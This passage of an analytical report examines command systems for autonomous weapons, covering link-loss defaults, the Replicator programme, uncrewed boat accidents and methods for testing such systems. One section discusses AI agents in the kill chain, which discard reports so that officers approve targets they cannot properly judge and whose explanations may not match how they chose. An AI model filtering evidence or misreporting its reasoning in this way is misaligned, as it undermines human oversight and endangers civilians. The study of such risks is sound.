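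The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is part of the background to this debate, and Oliverio's article links to earlier coverage of how it affected the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. This does not show that AI selected the school. To establish AI's role, an investigation would have to determine whether software proposed the target, how old its data were, what the reviewers saw and how long they had to check it. A school can end up on a target list because staff put it there without any AI, or because software repeated an error that people made in a database years earlier.

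### The case from combat, and the reply

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement using an example in which his own judgement failed. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

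In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that AI might have helped on the day of the shooting by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour, context and social cues to judge which. He says software instead compares patterns and produces probabilities. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians.

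Ramos's example also supports the other side, because he had experienced soldiers, several sources of information and air support, and he still made the wrong decision. Software isn't subject to the exhaustion and fear that affect people. People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

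Neither set of cases shows whether people or machines make more mistakes, because investigators write reports about disasters, but few people record the times an operator was right to stop an attack or to leave the machine alone. The Patriot shoot-downs also cast doubt on Ramos's boundary between sky and ground, since thousands of friendly flights made the sky over Iraq complex.

Ramos is more convincing about what a person can contribute. A soldier who has watched a street all morning may know that the man in the window hangs out washing every day, which no classifier can tell from a single picture. But this advantage depends on having time and independent information. A reviewer who has only a cropped image and ten seconds to decide knows little more than the software does. An army can give the reviewer a wider view and another minute when a munition is circling above a village. It can't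 do the same for a Patriot crew with a missile half a minute away, so the people who choose the system's mode and train the crew have to make most of the judgements beforehand.

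## What must the supporting command systems do?

A command system is the software, networks, data and displays that commanders and operators use to direct forces. It should show people what state their machines are in, which the Patriot tactical director did not know in April 2003. It also has to keep the machines' information current, because an autonomous weapon acts on the last information it received, however old.

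### Six kinds of information

The operator at the river sends a munition its task, its limits and the positions of friendly troops. The munition sends back its status (such as position, battery charge and mode), its detections, and a record of what it did and why. Any of these messages can arrive late or not at all. A message can also be false, because the enemy forged it or a sensor failed. The cases and defaults in the table are invented.

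| Information | Slow link | Jammed link | False message | Possible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The munition searches a road the tanks have left | A new task never arrives | The enemy sends an order of his own | Keep the last verified task until it expires |
| Limits | The munition attacks before a tighter limit arrives | The munition keeps limits that no longer fit | The enemy enlarges the search area | Never widen limits without full verification |
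| Friendly positions | Troops have moved since the report | The munition doesn't learn that troops have crossed | A forged position shields enemy tanks | Enlarge the no-strike zone as the report ages |
| Status | The map shows a robot where it used to be | A silent robot may be lost or merely out of contact | A robot reports "safe" while its gun is live | Show the age of each report and assume the gun is live |
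| Detections | The tank has moved before anyone sees the report | Other units never hear of the tank | A decoy draws an attack | Send a short message first, then a picture |
| Record | Investigators wait for it | It burns with the munition | Somebody has altered it | Send a short, signed record before the attack |

A slow link can do more harm than a dead one because it seems to work. An operator will notice a blank screen, but she may still rely on a map that is half a minute old, as the map was in the OFFSET exercise.

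Engineers can protect orders against forgery by adding a code that only the operator's equipment can produce, and a serial number that lets a munition reject a genuine order the enemy has recorded and sent again. It is harder to decide which stop orders a munition should obey. If munitions obey every stop order, an enemy with a transmitter can halt all thirty. If they obey only perfectly verified ones, they may ignore a genuine order damaged by interference and hit a bus. A munition could instead respond to a doubtful stop order by circling for a minute while it asks for confirmation, at most twice per flight. An enemy could then waste two minutes of the munition's flight, but the munition would ignore a third damaged order even if it was genuine.

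Friendly positions go out of date quickly. Suppose the order forbids attacks within 300 metres of a friendly vehicle, and the vehicle can drive at 10 metres a second. The safe distance grows with the age of the last report:

safe distance = 300 metres + (speed × age of report)

After one minute it is 900 metres, and after five minutes 3,300 metres. The captain's search area is a square with sides of 2 kilometres and a diagonal of about 2.8 kilometres. If one friendly vehicle was inside the square when the link failed, the munition can't safely attack anything there after about four minutes. This default protects the vehicle but lets an enemy stop the munition from attacking by jamming the link. The captain can avoid the problem by planning to keep his own vehicles out of the area until a fixed time, so that the munition can attack there until then without endangering them, even if the link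 fails.

Jamming may also reduce a link's capacity without cutting it. Suppose the link still carries 10 kilobits a second. A 50-byte message with the type, place and time of a detection gets through in 0.04 seconds. A 200-kilobyte picture takes 160 seconds, long enough for a tank moving at 10 metres a second to travel 1.6 kilometres. A 10-kilobyte cropped image of the vehicle takes eight seconds. The munition should therefore send the message first and the cropped image next. An operator who receives only the word "tank" has nothing to check it against, so her approval of the attack would merely repeat the software's judgement.

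### When the link is gone

Lucas, Harrison and colleagues (2024) say in *Command and Control in the Future*, a RAND Europe paper for the British defence ministry, that armed forces will need "reversionary modes", simpler ways of working to fall back on when the enemy disrupts communications. They expect different states of command and control to operate at the same time. At the river, the robots on the near bank may send full video while the munitions on the far side send nothing, so the operator has to know which state each machine is in.

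The best fallback depends on the machine. A ground robot can stop, though it may block the only track. A drone can climb to regain contact, return to where it last had a signal, or land. A munition running out of power has to attack, destroy itself or come down somewhere.

The right fallback when a link is lost also depends on the task. An interceptor defending a city against uncrewed aircraft should probably keep working, while a munition near a village should probably stop attacking. The commander should therefore choose the fallback for each mission, along with the other limits. If the manufacturers choose it instead, some machines in a mixed group may respond to jamming by flying home while others land or circle, and those flying home may cross the paths of those circling.

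### Mixed fleets and separate control stations

An army that buys from several makers has to connect their machines to its own command systems. Suppose it has vehicles from six makers and five systems that need their data: the operator's display, the brigade's map, the artillery network, air defence and the maintenance records. If engineers connect each maker to each system separately, they need 30 translation programs, and an update by one maker can break five of them. With a shared message format, they need only one program for each maker and each system, or 11 in all.

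The format also has to define what the messages mean. One maker may measure altitude from sea level and another from the launch point, so two drones sent to different heights could collide. The command "hold" may make one drone hover and another land.

A common picture is a single, shared map of what all the units have reported. The software that builds it has to decide which reports describe the same object. If two drones from different makers each report a tank, and the positions are 80 metres apart, there may be two tanks, or one tank with an error in its reported position. Counting one tank twice wastes a munition, while merging two tanks into one leaves a tank unattacked. The software can decide better if every report gives its time and likely error in the same format.

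Without these links, each maker's vehicles need their own control station, and the operator has to transfer information between stations herself. She reads a position off one tablet and types it into another. When the captain adds a no-strike area, she enters it on three screens and could make a mistake on each. The operator who could direct seven unarmed robots took five seconds to switch from one to another. If she also has to change tablets and find her place on a different map, switching might take 15 seconds, which would lengthen each intervention to 25 seconds and reduce her fan-out to four (90 ÷ 25 + 1 = 4.6).

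A US counter-drone task force concluded from its own tests that defenders need a common command and control system, according to Joint Base San Antonio. The task force said this while announcing a $20 billion purchasing agreement, so the statement also served to justify the agreement.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Maven software became the core of its plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Every service is still building its own software beside it, according to Small Wars Journal. The journal summarises an article calling for government-owned coordinating software that works with any maker's machines. Government ownership would make it easier to replace a supplier. But a fault in shared software would spread to everyone using it, which is a reason to keep several systems, as Lucas and colleagues recommend. The two aims are compatible if the separate systems use the same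 message formats.

### What Replicator's software contracts delivered

The largest American attempt to field a mixed fleet quickly was Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines in the air, on land and at sea within two years, at a cost of about $1 billion. The Pentagon later added software, and the second round of purchases emphasised command and control, teamwork between different machines, and communications that can withstand disruption, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, a history by two of the programme's insiders (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Those who proposed other new equipment in that round had to pay for it, but Hicks exempted the software. This suggests that she saw it as a shared need that no single service would fund.

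In November 2024 DIU, the Pentagon unit that ran the programme, chose seven companies to build prototypes, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat were to make the command links more resilient under a project called ORIENT, which drew 130 proposals. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were chosen for the other project, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, which drew 165. Their software was to coordinate swarms of "hundreds or thousands" of machines automatically, according to DefenseScoop. DIU did not disclose the value of the contracts or a timetable.

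The military had received hundreds of machines by the deadline in August 2025, according to officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). T. S. Allen, who had directed the programme until a few months earlier, considered the mission accomplished and told Inside Defense that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract (Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether industry met the goal on time. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

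These figures count only machines, not the software that controls them. The best-known account of that software is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which a forum user called commander reposted. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies. In Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, Anduril's software connected drones from several makers, but the drones sometimes had trouble coordinating and performing tasks when the operator couldn't see them, which is when an operator most needs the software. However, the exercise may have taken place before Anduril won its Replicator contract, so it isn't reliable evidence of what the contract delivered.

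The same sources said that DIU did not rigorously test machines and software before buying them, and that three of about a dozen systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. An Army intelligence analysis suggested that the Switchblade loitering munition would be vulnerable to jamming. Its maker had improved versions, but the Army declined to buy them for Replicator because they would have caused delays. A deadline for delivering a set number of weapons gives officials a reason to accept weapons that cannot yet cope with losing their communications link.

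Others involved in Replicator called it largely a success and said setbacks were normal in such a fast programme. The Pentagon has since moved it to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That group received $225 million when it was set up in late 2025, and the spending proposal for fiscal 2027 would give it $54.6 billion, according to Trimble, in *Debrief*. In January 2026, 14 months after choosing the seven companies, DIU evidently still needed software that can direct machines of any make, and it opened its orchestrator competition to find it.

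Congress has also had trouble judging the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) notes that some members found it hard to get information, and it lists the number of people needed to operate thousands of machines as an open issue. Better coordination software could reduce that number, so the software's performance affects staffing as well as control.

### Failures in trials of uncrewed boats

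The US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats show what can go wrong between machines and software from different makers. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes two accidents. In July 2025, a boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it from the side and jumped over its deck. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and was rescued.

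A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. After the collision, DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, according to two other people. The company stands by its product. Dawn does not say whether this was L3Harris's Replicator contract.

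The reported causes come from one unnamed source, and the Navy declined to comment, so it is unclear which message failed. But the collision shows that stopping isn't always a safe default, because a boat that stops in front of others becomes an obstacle. A moving boat needs to detect obstacles with its own sensors instead of relying on the other boat to report its position. The towing accident suggests a simpler precaution, a physical switch that disconnects the engine regardless of software commands.

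The reposted article also reports that during a demonstration in California in August 2025, a BlackSea boat drifted away after its rudder failed, and software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Some participants nevertheless considered the exercise a success. None of these accounts gives the number of successful trials, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. They do show that faults in the engine, the rudder, the object recognition and the links between programs can look alike to an operator on shore, who sees only that a boat isn't doing what she ordered. Status messages should help her tell these faults apart, because she can restart a program remotely but has to send a crew to fix a rudder.

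### Gaps that British and Danish studies found

The RAND Europe papers, which draw on published research and expert seminars, treat command and control as people and technology working together and look ahead to 2040. Lucas and colleagues find that the British ministry needs ways to measure command and control and a shared idea of what "good" looks like in different conditions. They also want it to plan how it will retire old systems, and to recruit and keep people with technical skills, for whom it competes with private companies. They warn against expecting to buy a solution off the shelf, and the experience of Replicator supports that warning.

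An average delay can hide the most dangerous failures. Suppose the operator at the river sends all 30 munitions a new no-strike area. The update reaches 27 of them in ten seconds and the other three in four minutes. The average delay is only 33 seconds, but three munitions could have struck inside the area at any point in those four minutes. A useful measure would record the slowest delivery as well as the average.

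Ellis, Lucas and colleagues (2024) concentrate on people and organisations in a companion paper, *Command and Control in the Future*. They want training to prepare staff to work with limited guidance and no contact with a higher headquarters. They also say that new technology needs to be joined to existing equipment and ways of working, and note that many attempts to transform defence organisations fail. Neither paper makes detailed recommendations. They are more useful to the ministry in deciding what to plan for than to an engineer deciding what a munition should do after losing its link.

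Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, study decision-support systems for the Danish armed forces. They analysed doctrine and cases from Ukraine and Gaza, and interviewed seven Danish and American specialists from the military and industry. They expect AI to combine intelligence faster and improve commanders' decisions, and recommend that Denmark use more of it. But they also describe several weaknesses:

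- Companies own many of the models, and armed forces can't see how these reach their results.
- Software that runs on commercial cloud servers makes a headquarters dependent on the provider.
- An enemy can "poison" the data, for example by placing decoys where drones will photograph them.
- The volume of data may overwhelm the people who are supposed to check the results.

A command system that depends on the cloud has another link that can fail. Brigade headquarters may lose the program that plans the munitions' tasks while the operator still has contact with them. The headquarters then needs a smaller program on its own computers, or officers who can plan with a map. Poisoned data is harder to notice than a lost connection, because every radio link works and every message is genuine even though the picture of the battlefield is wrong.

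The study also finds a gap in commanders' knowledge. The law of war judges an attack partly by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks. Seven interviews can't establish how much is enough. An officer about to approve a target can't read a 200-page test report, but a one-line warning that nobody has tested the classifier in snow could change her decision. The researchers also want Denmark to examine whether its defence law gives these systems enough access to civilian data.

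### When software takes the initiative

AI agents could make it harder for commanders to know what their information is based on. An agent here is a large language model connected to tools such as databases and drones, with a memory and a program that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic (2026) quotes this aim in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* and argues that such agents take over initiative and interpretation before anyone asks a person to approve a target.

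An agent takes the initiative when it decides which drone should look again, whether the evidence is sufficient and when to consult a person. It interprets information when it decides what a report means and which of two conflicting reports to trust. It also breaks the commander's purpose into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, and its memory of earlier cases affects how it treats new ones. Davidovic accepts that these abilities make agents attractive for combining battlefield data, but argues that they leave the person at the end of the process with little to judge.

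Suppose a brigade commander asks an agent to find tanks that could reach the river before six. The agent goes through 1,000 reports, sets 980 aside and presents three probable tanks, with the other 20 reports as evidence. One of the three is actually a tractor, and the 980 reports include a farmer's message that tractors are using the same road. The commander reads the evidence carefully but doesn't see that message, and approves all three targets.

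Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must be part of the explanation of what happened. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The missing alibi explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Similarly, the 980 reports that the agent set aside explain the attack on the tractor better than the officer's approval does.

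Davidovic considers the objection that developers and testers have already exercised human judgement. She replies that an agent's goals and memory change, which can lead to outcomes too far from what the developers and testers intended. People could also supervise the agent, but she thinks it would process too much for anyone to follow in real time without a second agent, and that agent would also have to interpret.

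A defender of such software can reply that it can also attach the reports behind each proposal, estimate how certain it is and point out contradictions. Davidovic's own description partly supports this. In one of her examples, an agent detects that a drone's count of vehicles doesn't match a patrol's description or an intercepted request for fuel, and treats the mismatch as important. She expects that an older program would simply show the reading with the highest confidence. An officer could therefore see more of the uncertainty with an agent than without one.

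Human staffs also select information, since no general reads every report. But a general can question the intelligence officer about what she left out, and she has to answer for it. He can also question an agent, but its explanation may not match how it made the selection. Davidovic replies to the defenders that a person who reasons only over data chosen by an agent isn't exercising judgement in any substantial sense. This goes too far if the agent shows the officer a real contradiction and she rejects the target because of it, but it is convincing if the agent has discarded the contradiction.

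Her argument is conceptual, and she does not test how often agents leave out something important. She uses Anduril's Lattice, a command system that combines sensor data, to illustrate what such agents might do, but notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language model. The concern may still call for different rules, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under such a rule, a program on a headquarters server could face the kind of review that now applies to a missile launcher.

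Davidovic thinks a ban on agents for these tasks is unrealistic. Among other safeguards, she recommends better testing and keeping some parts of the agent's program out of the language model's control. The second would help with the farmer's message. If the officer checked 20 of the 980 discarded reports at random, she would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. A fixed rule could instead send her every report that mentions civilians or friendly troops near a proposed target, regardless of how the agent assessed it. Reading 60 such reports at ten seconds each would take her ten minutes, and the commander would have to decide before the battle whether to allow her that time.

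## Which research methods can answer these questions?

Nobody knows how often an agent leaves out an important report, or whether an officer with ten extra minutes would find it. To answer such questions, researchers can interview officers, play board wargames with them, put operators in simulators, test machines in a training area or study the records of a war.

### Judging machines that don't exist yet

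Oskarsson and colleagues used a board game because the systems were "not deployed or conceptual", a difficulty that affects the other methods too. A captain who says he could command 40 drones may be picturing drones that report only tanks. If the real drones also report warm rocks, his answer does not apply to them.

Machines keep changing after they are built. Halsør and colleagues, for example, changed the operator's interface throughout their swarm simulations. This improved the interface, but combining results from all the runs could be misleading, because a problem in an early run may have disappeared by the last one.

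In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays the part of software that nobody has written yet, so that researchers can study how people would use it. *Effectiveness of an Expendable Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, by Andersson, Halme and colleagues, describes how Swedish researchers used the method to find out which voice commands soldiers need for a ground vehicle. The hidden person may understand a vague order better than the finished software will, so the method can overstate how well a machine would perform.

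Researchers can also work through an imaginary mission on paper. *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) describes two fictional missions for small vehicles that spend three weeks without human contact. In one, the vehicle watches ships outside an enemy harbour, and in the other it attacks designated ships there. The map includes a neutral country, a demilitarised zone and fishing grounds, so researchers can identify problems such as nets and neutral warships before any navy has bought the vehicle. This method can't show how often these problems would occur.

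Researchers who expect the machine to change can learn more by studying the person using it, because findings about people are likely to stay valid for longer. A result about one menu may be out of date in months, but the time a person needs to recognise a bus in a blurred picture will probably be much the same in five years.

### Five methods compared

The table gives typical examples of each method. It measures cost mainly in people's time, which is easier to compare across countries than money.

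| Method | What it can show | Usual sample | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What people expect, fear and think they need | 18 people in the Estonian study | About an hour per person, plus analysis | People judge a machine they have never used |
| Board wargames | Which decisions come up, and who would have to make them | 3 to 7 officers per Swedish workshop | A few hours of play, and cheap changes to the rules | The board does work that an operator would have to do |
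| Simulators with operators | What people do under time pressure, and how two versions compare | 35 people and 16 battles in a Finnish study | Building and checking the models, then a day or more of play | The simulated machines, sensors or terrain are too simple |
| Live trials | Whether machines, radios and crews work together | One or two teams with a few machines | Weeks of preparation, a training area and safety staff | Easy targets, a tame enemy and few repetitions |
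| Combat records | What happens against a real enemy | Thousands of missions | Little to collect, but soldiers and civilians suffer from the failures | Missing failures and nothing to compare with |

Wargames are better at finding problems than at measuring them. In early 2020, Swedish researchers played out a war in the Baltic region with teams for each side, which produced a set of dilemmas for further analysis. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *The Usefulness of Analytical Wargaming* describes a 2025–27 project in which researchers are still investigating which problems such games suit and how to run them.

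Simulator experiments come closer to measurement. Andersson and colleagues used a simulator to test Laykka, a cheap, remote-controlled ground vehicle that its operator can blow up beside an enemy vehicle. Twenty-six reserve officer students, in four groups, played attacking forces of up to eight infantry fighting vehicles and 56 soldiers. Two staff officers each fought two of the groups, steering up to ten Laykkas alone, while seven military observers watched. The 16 battles lasted 13 minutes on average, so a day's work by 35 people produced about three and a half hours of fighting.

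The Laykka robots crippled the attackers in 14 of the 16 simulated battles. In one of the other two, artillery killed the operator before he had used any of them, and the attackers advanced without resistance. An interview might not have revealed how completely the robots depended on one person.

The experiment can't show how much the robots added, because no group attacked a defence without them. It also left out jamming. With only 16 battles, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent even if the battles had been independent, which they weren't, because the same two operators fought all of them. The first author also developed Laykka, although the observers' tasks included checking that the simulated vehicle did not perform better than the real one. Andersson and colleagues did no statistical testing, but they acknowledge the small sample and call for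 the study to be repeated.

Simulators can introduce errors. Halsør and colleagues used two programs whose trees and buildings differed slightly in height, so a drone's view could in principle be clear in one program and blocked in the other. They still preferred simulation for an initial study because peacetime rules limit where and when drones may fly, often more strictly in military areas than in unpopulated civilian ones. A realistic live trial also needs friendly and enemy units operating around the drones.

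Live trials therefore tend to be small and short. FFI's *LandX22* describes a Norwegian trial of uncrewed systems against an attacking mechanised force. Integrating the systems took a week in September 2022, and the trial ran for four days in October, the last of which was for visitors. Another FFI experiment used four drones and two ground vehicles. Such trials reveal faults in radios, batteries and software that a simulator leaves out, but three days is rarely long enough to repeat a mission as often as measuring a failure rate requires.

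Combat records come from missions against a real enemy, but they can leave out failures. Ukraine's ground robots complete hundreds of missions a day, and the published totals count only successes. A useful record would list every launch, with the software version, the weather, any jamming and the result. Even a complete record could mislead, because commanders don't assign machines at random. If they send robots on the most dangerous routes, robots will lose more loads than drivers do, even where robots are the better choice.

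### The Swedish inventory of 63 methods

Researchers who want to assess a command system have plenty of instruments to choose from. Melbi, Oskarsson and Stenius, in *Methodology for Assessment of C2 systems*, found 63 methods in a literature review and sorted them into 14 focus areas:

| Focus area | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 14 |
| Performance | 11 |
| Decision support | 6 |
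| Several areas at once | 6 |
| Communication | 4 |
| Interface | 4 |
| Teamwork | 4 |
| Workload | 4 |
| Collaboration | 2 |
| Resilience | 2 |
| Risk analysis | 2 |
| Team situation awareness | 2 |
| Human error | 1 |
| Sensemaking | 1 |

A quarter of the methods, counting the two for teams, concern situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of what matters for the task. Five methods, or 8 per cent, cover human error, resilience and risk analysis. Yet an army that gives weapons more autonomy most needs to know how people fail to notice that a target is wrong, what happens when the communications link is lost and how likely a disaster is.

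The counts are only a rough guide to where knowledge is missing. One good method for studying human error may be more useful than ten poor ones, and the six broad methods may also cover error. There may be fourteen methods for situation awareness because researchers disagree on how to measure it. Melbi and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every purpose and that users have to adapt the methods. None of the 14 areas is called decision rights, so a researcher studying whether the captain or the operator should approve an attack will probably have to combine several methods, such as one for performance and one for teamwork.

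### Measuring what operators know and how hard they work

A common model divides situation awareness into three levels. For example, the operator at the river perceives that a munition has turned east, understands that it is now heading for the village, and foresees that it will arrive in two minutes. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) compares three ways of measuring situation awareness.

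The easiest method is to ask operators or observers to rate the operator's awareness of the situation after the mission. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but an operator who never noticed a bus in the area may still rate her own awareness highly. A popular questionnaire asks how well people understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. Critics say it largely measures workload, and a review of earlier studies found that it did not predict how well people answered factual questions about the situation.

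Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as how long an operator takes to react when a munition leaves its area. Software can log this without interrupting her. But a slow reaction may mean she didn't notice, or that she noticed and was waiting for the captain.

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to ask the operator factual questions during the mission. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, hide the displays and ask, for example, which munition has the least battery power left. The score is the share of correct answers. In an exercise, a question about the mode of the Patriot batteries might have exposed the tactical director's mistake. In another technique, researchers leave the displays on, wait until the operator is ready for a question and time her answer. Green and colleagues report that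 both techniques are reliable and predict performance about equally well.

Real missions don't stop for questions, however, so stopping to ask them makes an operational test less realistic. Green and colleagues suggest adding short separate sessions, in a simulator or during planned pauses. They also propose scoring the reports that a commander requests anyway. An operator who reports correctly on 36 of the 50 known items she should have reported on scores 72 per cent. They stress that nobody has validated this method yet. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied brain recordings as another way to avoid freezing the task. They had fewer than 30 participants for each type of recording.

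A trial's result can depend on how it measures situation awareness. *Measuring situation awareness in command and control* compared three measures in the same kind of task. Only the freeze technique was significantly related to performance, and none of the three was significantly related to the others. Two trials that both report "better awareness" may therefore have measured different things.

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. An operator who gives 90 for mental demand, 85 for time pressure, 80 for effort, 45 for frustration, 40 for poor performance and 20 for physical demand has an average of 60. The average doesn't show that she felt heavy time pressure, so researchers should publish the separate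 ratings as well.

Heart rate and other physical signs can track workload from minute to minute, as they did in the OFFSET exercise, but they also respond to stress and movement. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen point out that pilots work in teams. Operators do too. If the captain takes over the radio, the operator's workload falls and the captain's rises, and a study that measures only the operator would count this as an improvement.

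An experiment should measure workload, situation awareness and the result of the mission, because low workload can come with poor awareness, and good awareness doesn't guarantee success. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which people understood the situation less well under full automation than when they did some or all of the work themselves. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

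### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a munition completes 60 trials without attacking a wrong target. That sounds convincing, but a munition that fails in 1 per cent of its missions would pass the same test more than half the time. If the trials are independent, the calculation is:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)^(number of trials)

If the failure rate is 5 per cent, the chance of 60 trials without a failure is 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so after 60 clean trials they can rule out rates above about 5 per cent, but not lower ones. For larger tests without failures, three divided by the number of trials approximates this limit.

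| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that hit the target three times out of three in Ukraine's September test could thus have a product that misses more often than it hits. The captain who assumed that his classifier mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks would need to test it on 149 different civilian vehicles without a mistake to support that figure. To show that failures occur less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. If each trial destroys a $400 drone, 3,000 trials would cost $1.2 million, excluding targets and staff.

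Trials alone are impractical for measuring very rare errors. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights in 2003, or about one in 20,000. Showing that a system's error rate is lower than that would take 60,000 flights without an error, more than the coalition flew in that war.

Trials provide less evidence when they resemble each other. If testers show the classifier 30 vehicles 100 times each, they have 3,000 results. But if it nearly always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, they have learned about only 30 vehicles, and the failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Testers need different vehicles, weather and landscapes, including ones they expect to be difficult.

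A software update can invalidate a test. Testers who run 20 trials a day need 150 days for 3,000. If the supplier changes the classifier every 30 days, no version gets more than 600 trials, so testers can't show a rate below 0.5 per cent. An army can respond by freezing the classifier while other parts change, or by testing each new version on a large store of recorded images. Recorded images are easy to reuse, but they don't test the radio, the navigation or the operator. Engineers who see the images may tune the software to pass, so testers should keep some images secret.

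### An experiment on jamming

The claim that autonomy keeps weapons useful under jamming is a good one to test because it clearly predicts that jamming will impair autonomous units less than remotely controlled ones. Researchers could give the same mission to crewed, remotely controlled and autonomous units, each with and without jamming. Each unit would have to stop enemy tanks from crossing a river for two hours, with 20 civilian vehicles in the area and people playing the enemy.

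McGuinness and Ebbage's *Assessing Human Factors in Command and Control* describes an early model, in which pairs of military participants led the same simulated reconnaissance operation with standard voice radio and with a digitised system. Twelve teams could similarly each play all six versions, for 72 runs in total. Each team should get the versions in a different order and on different maps of equal difficulty, because people improve with practice and remember the terrain. The numbers of vehicles and weapons should stay the same. Players shouldn't know in advance whether or when the jamming will start.

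| Score | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Whether any tank crosses within two hours, and after how many minutes |
| Wrong engagements | Attacks on civilian, friendly or surrendering targets, according to the simulator's log |
| Staff needed | Working hours of everyone involved, including planners, route scanners and mechanics |
| Operator load | A workload questionnaire after each run, with factual questions in separate short sessions |

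Suppose the remotely controlled units succeed in nine of 12 runs without jamming and four of 12 with it, while the autonomous units succeed in eight and seven. Jamming has then reduced the remotely controlled units' successes by five and the autonomous units' by only one, as the claim predicts. But the difference between seven and four successes under jamming could easily be due to chance. If the true success rates were 58 and 33 per cent, researchers would need roughly 60 independent jammed runs with each kind of unit for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Recording the minutes until the first tank crosses should reduce this number, because a time provides more information than a yes or no.

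The crewed units matter because a crew can keep fighting without a radio link. If crewed units succeed as often as autonomous ones with fewer wrong engagements, the case for autonomy has to be that it saves lives or staff. The researchers should also write down beforehand how many extra wrong engagements would outweigh a higher success rate, so that supporters and opponents can't each pick the measure that favors their side.

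Researchers can't use a simulator to measure how often a real classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, because that error rate is one of the simulator's inputs. They could take the rate from tests with real images, and repeat some runs at 2 and 5 per cent to see whether their conclusion changes. They could then run two of the versions live. If operators take 60 seconds to find tanks in the live trial but were simulated as taking 20, the simulated results are too favourable.

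### Research first or fielding first?

Those who want to field systems first can argue that waiting leads to more deaths and that the war in Ukraine changes too quickly for long studies. Ground robots near Kupiansk came to last far fewer missions as the enemy adapted, and no laboratory could have measured that decline in advance. A two-year study may end up describing a machine that nobody uses any more. Soldiers who have the equipment also find uses for it that its designers missed, and officers no longer have to imagine it.

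Those who want research first reply that people die while the lessons are being learned, including civilians who never agreed to take part. Some faults are also hard to fix later. Green and colleagues consider the final operational test the evaluator's last chance to find problems with situation awareness before a system comes into wide use.

Armies can also draw the wrong lesson from experience, as the US Army did when the 1991 Gulf War made it confident in Patriot's automatic mode. An army that learns about a weapon by deploying it has to record near misses and give someone the authority to act on them.

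The case for fielding first is strong for a remotely controlled supply robot, which usually loses only its load when it fails. It is much weaker for a munition that chooses its own targets, because mistakes are irreversible and a few months of use can't reveal the rare ones. An army can test target-recognition software in the field by running it in the background while a person flies the drone and picks the targets. The software records what it would have attacked, and reviewers compare this with what was there. This could supply thousands of cases from real battlefields. The reviewers would still need a reliable way to identify each vehicle, and the enemy may behave differently once the weapons attack by themselves.

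### Assessing one capability at a time

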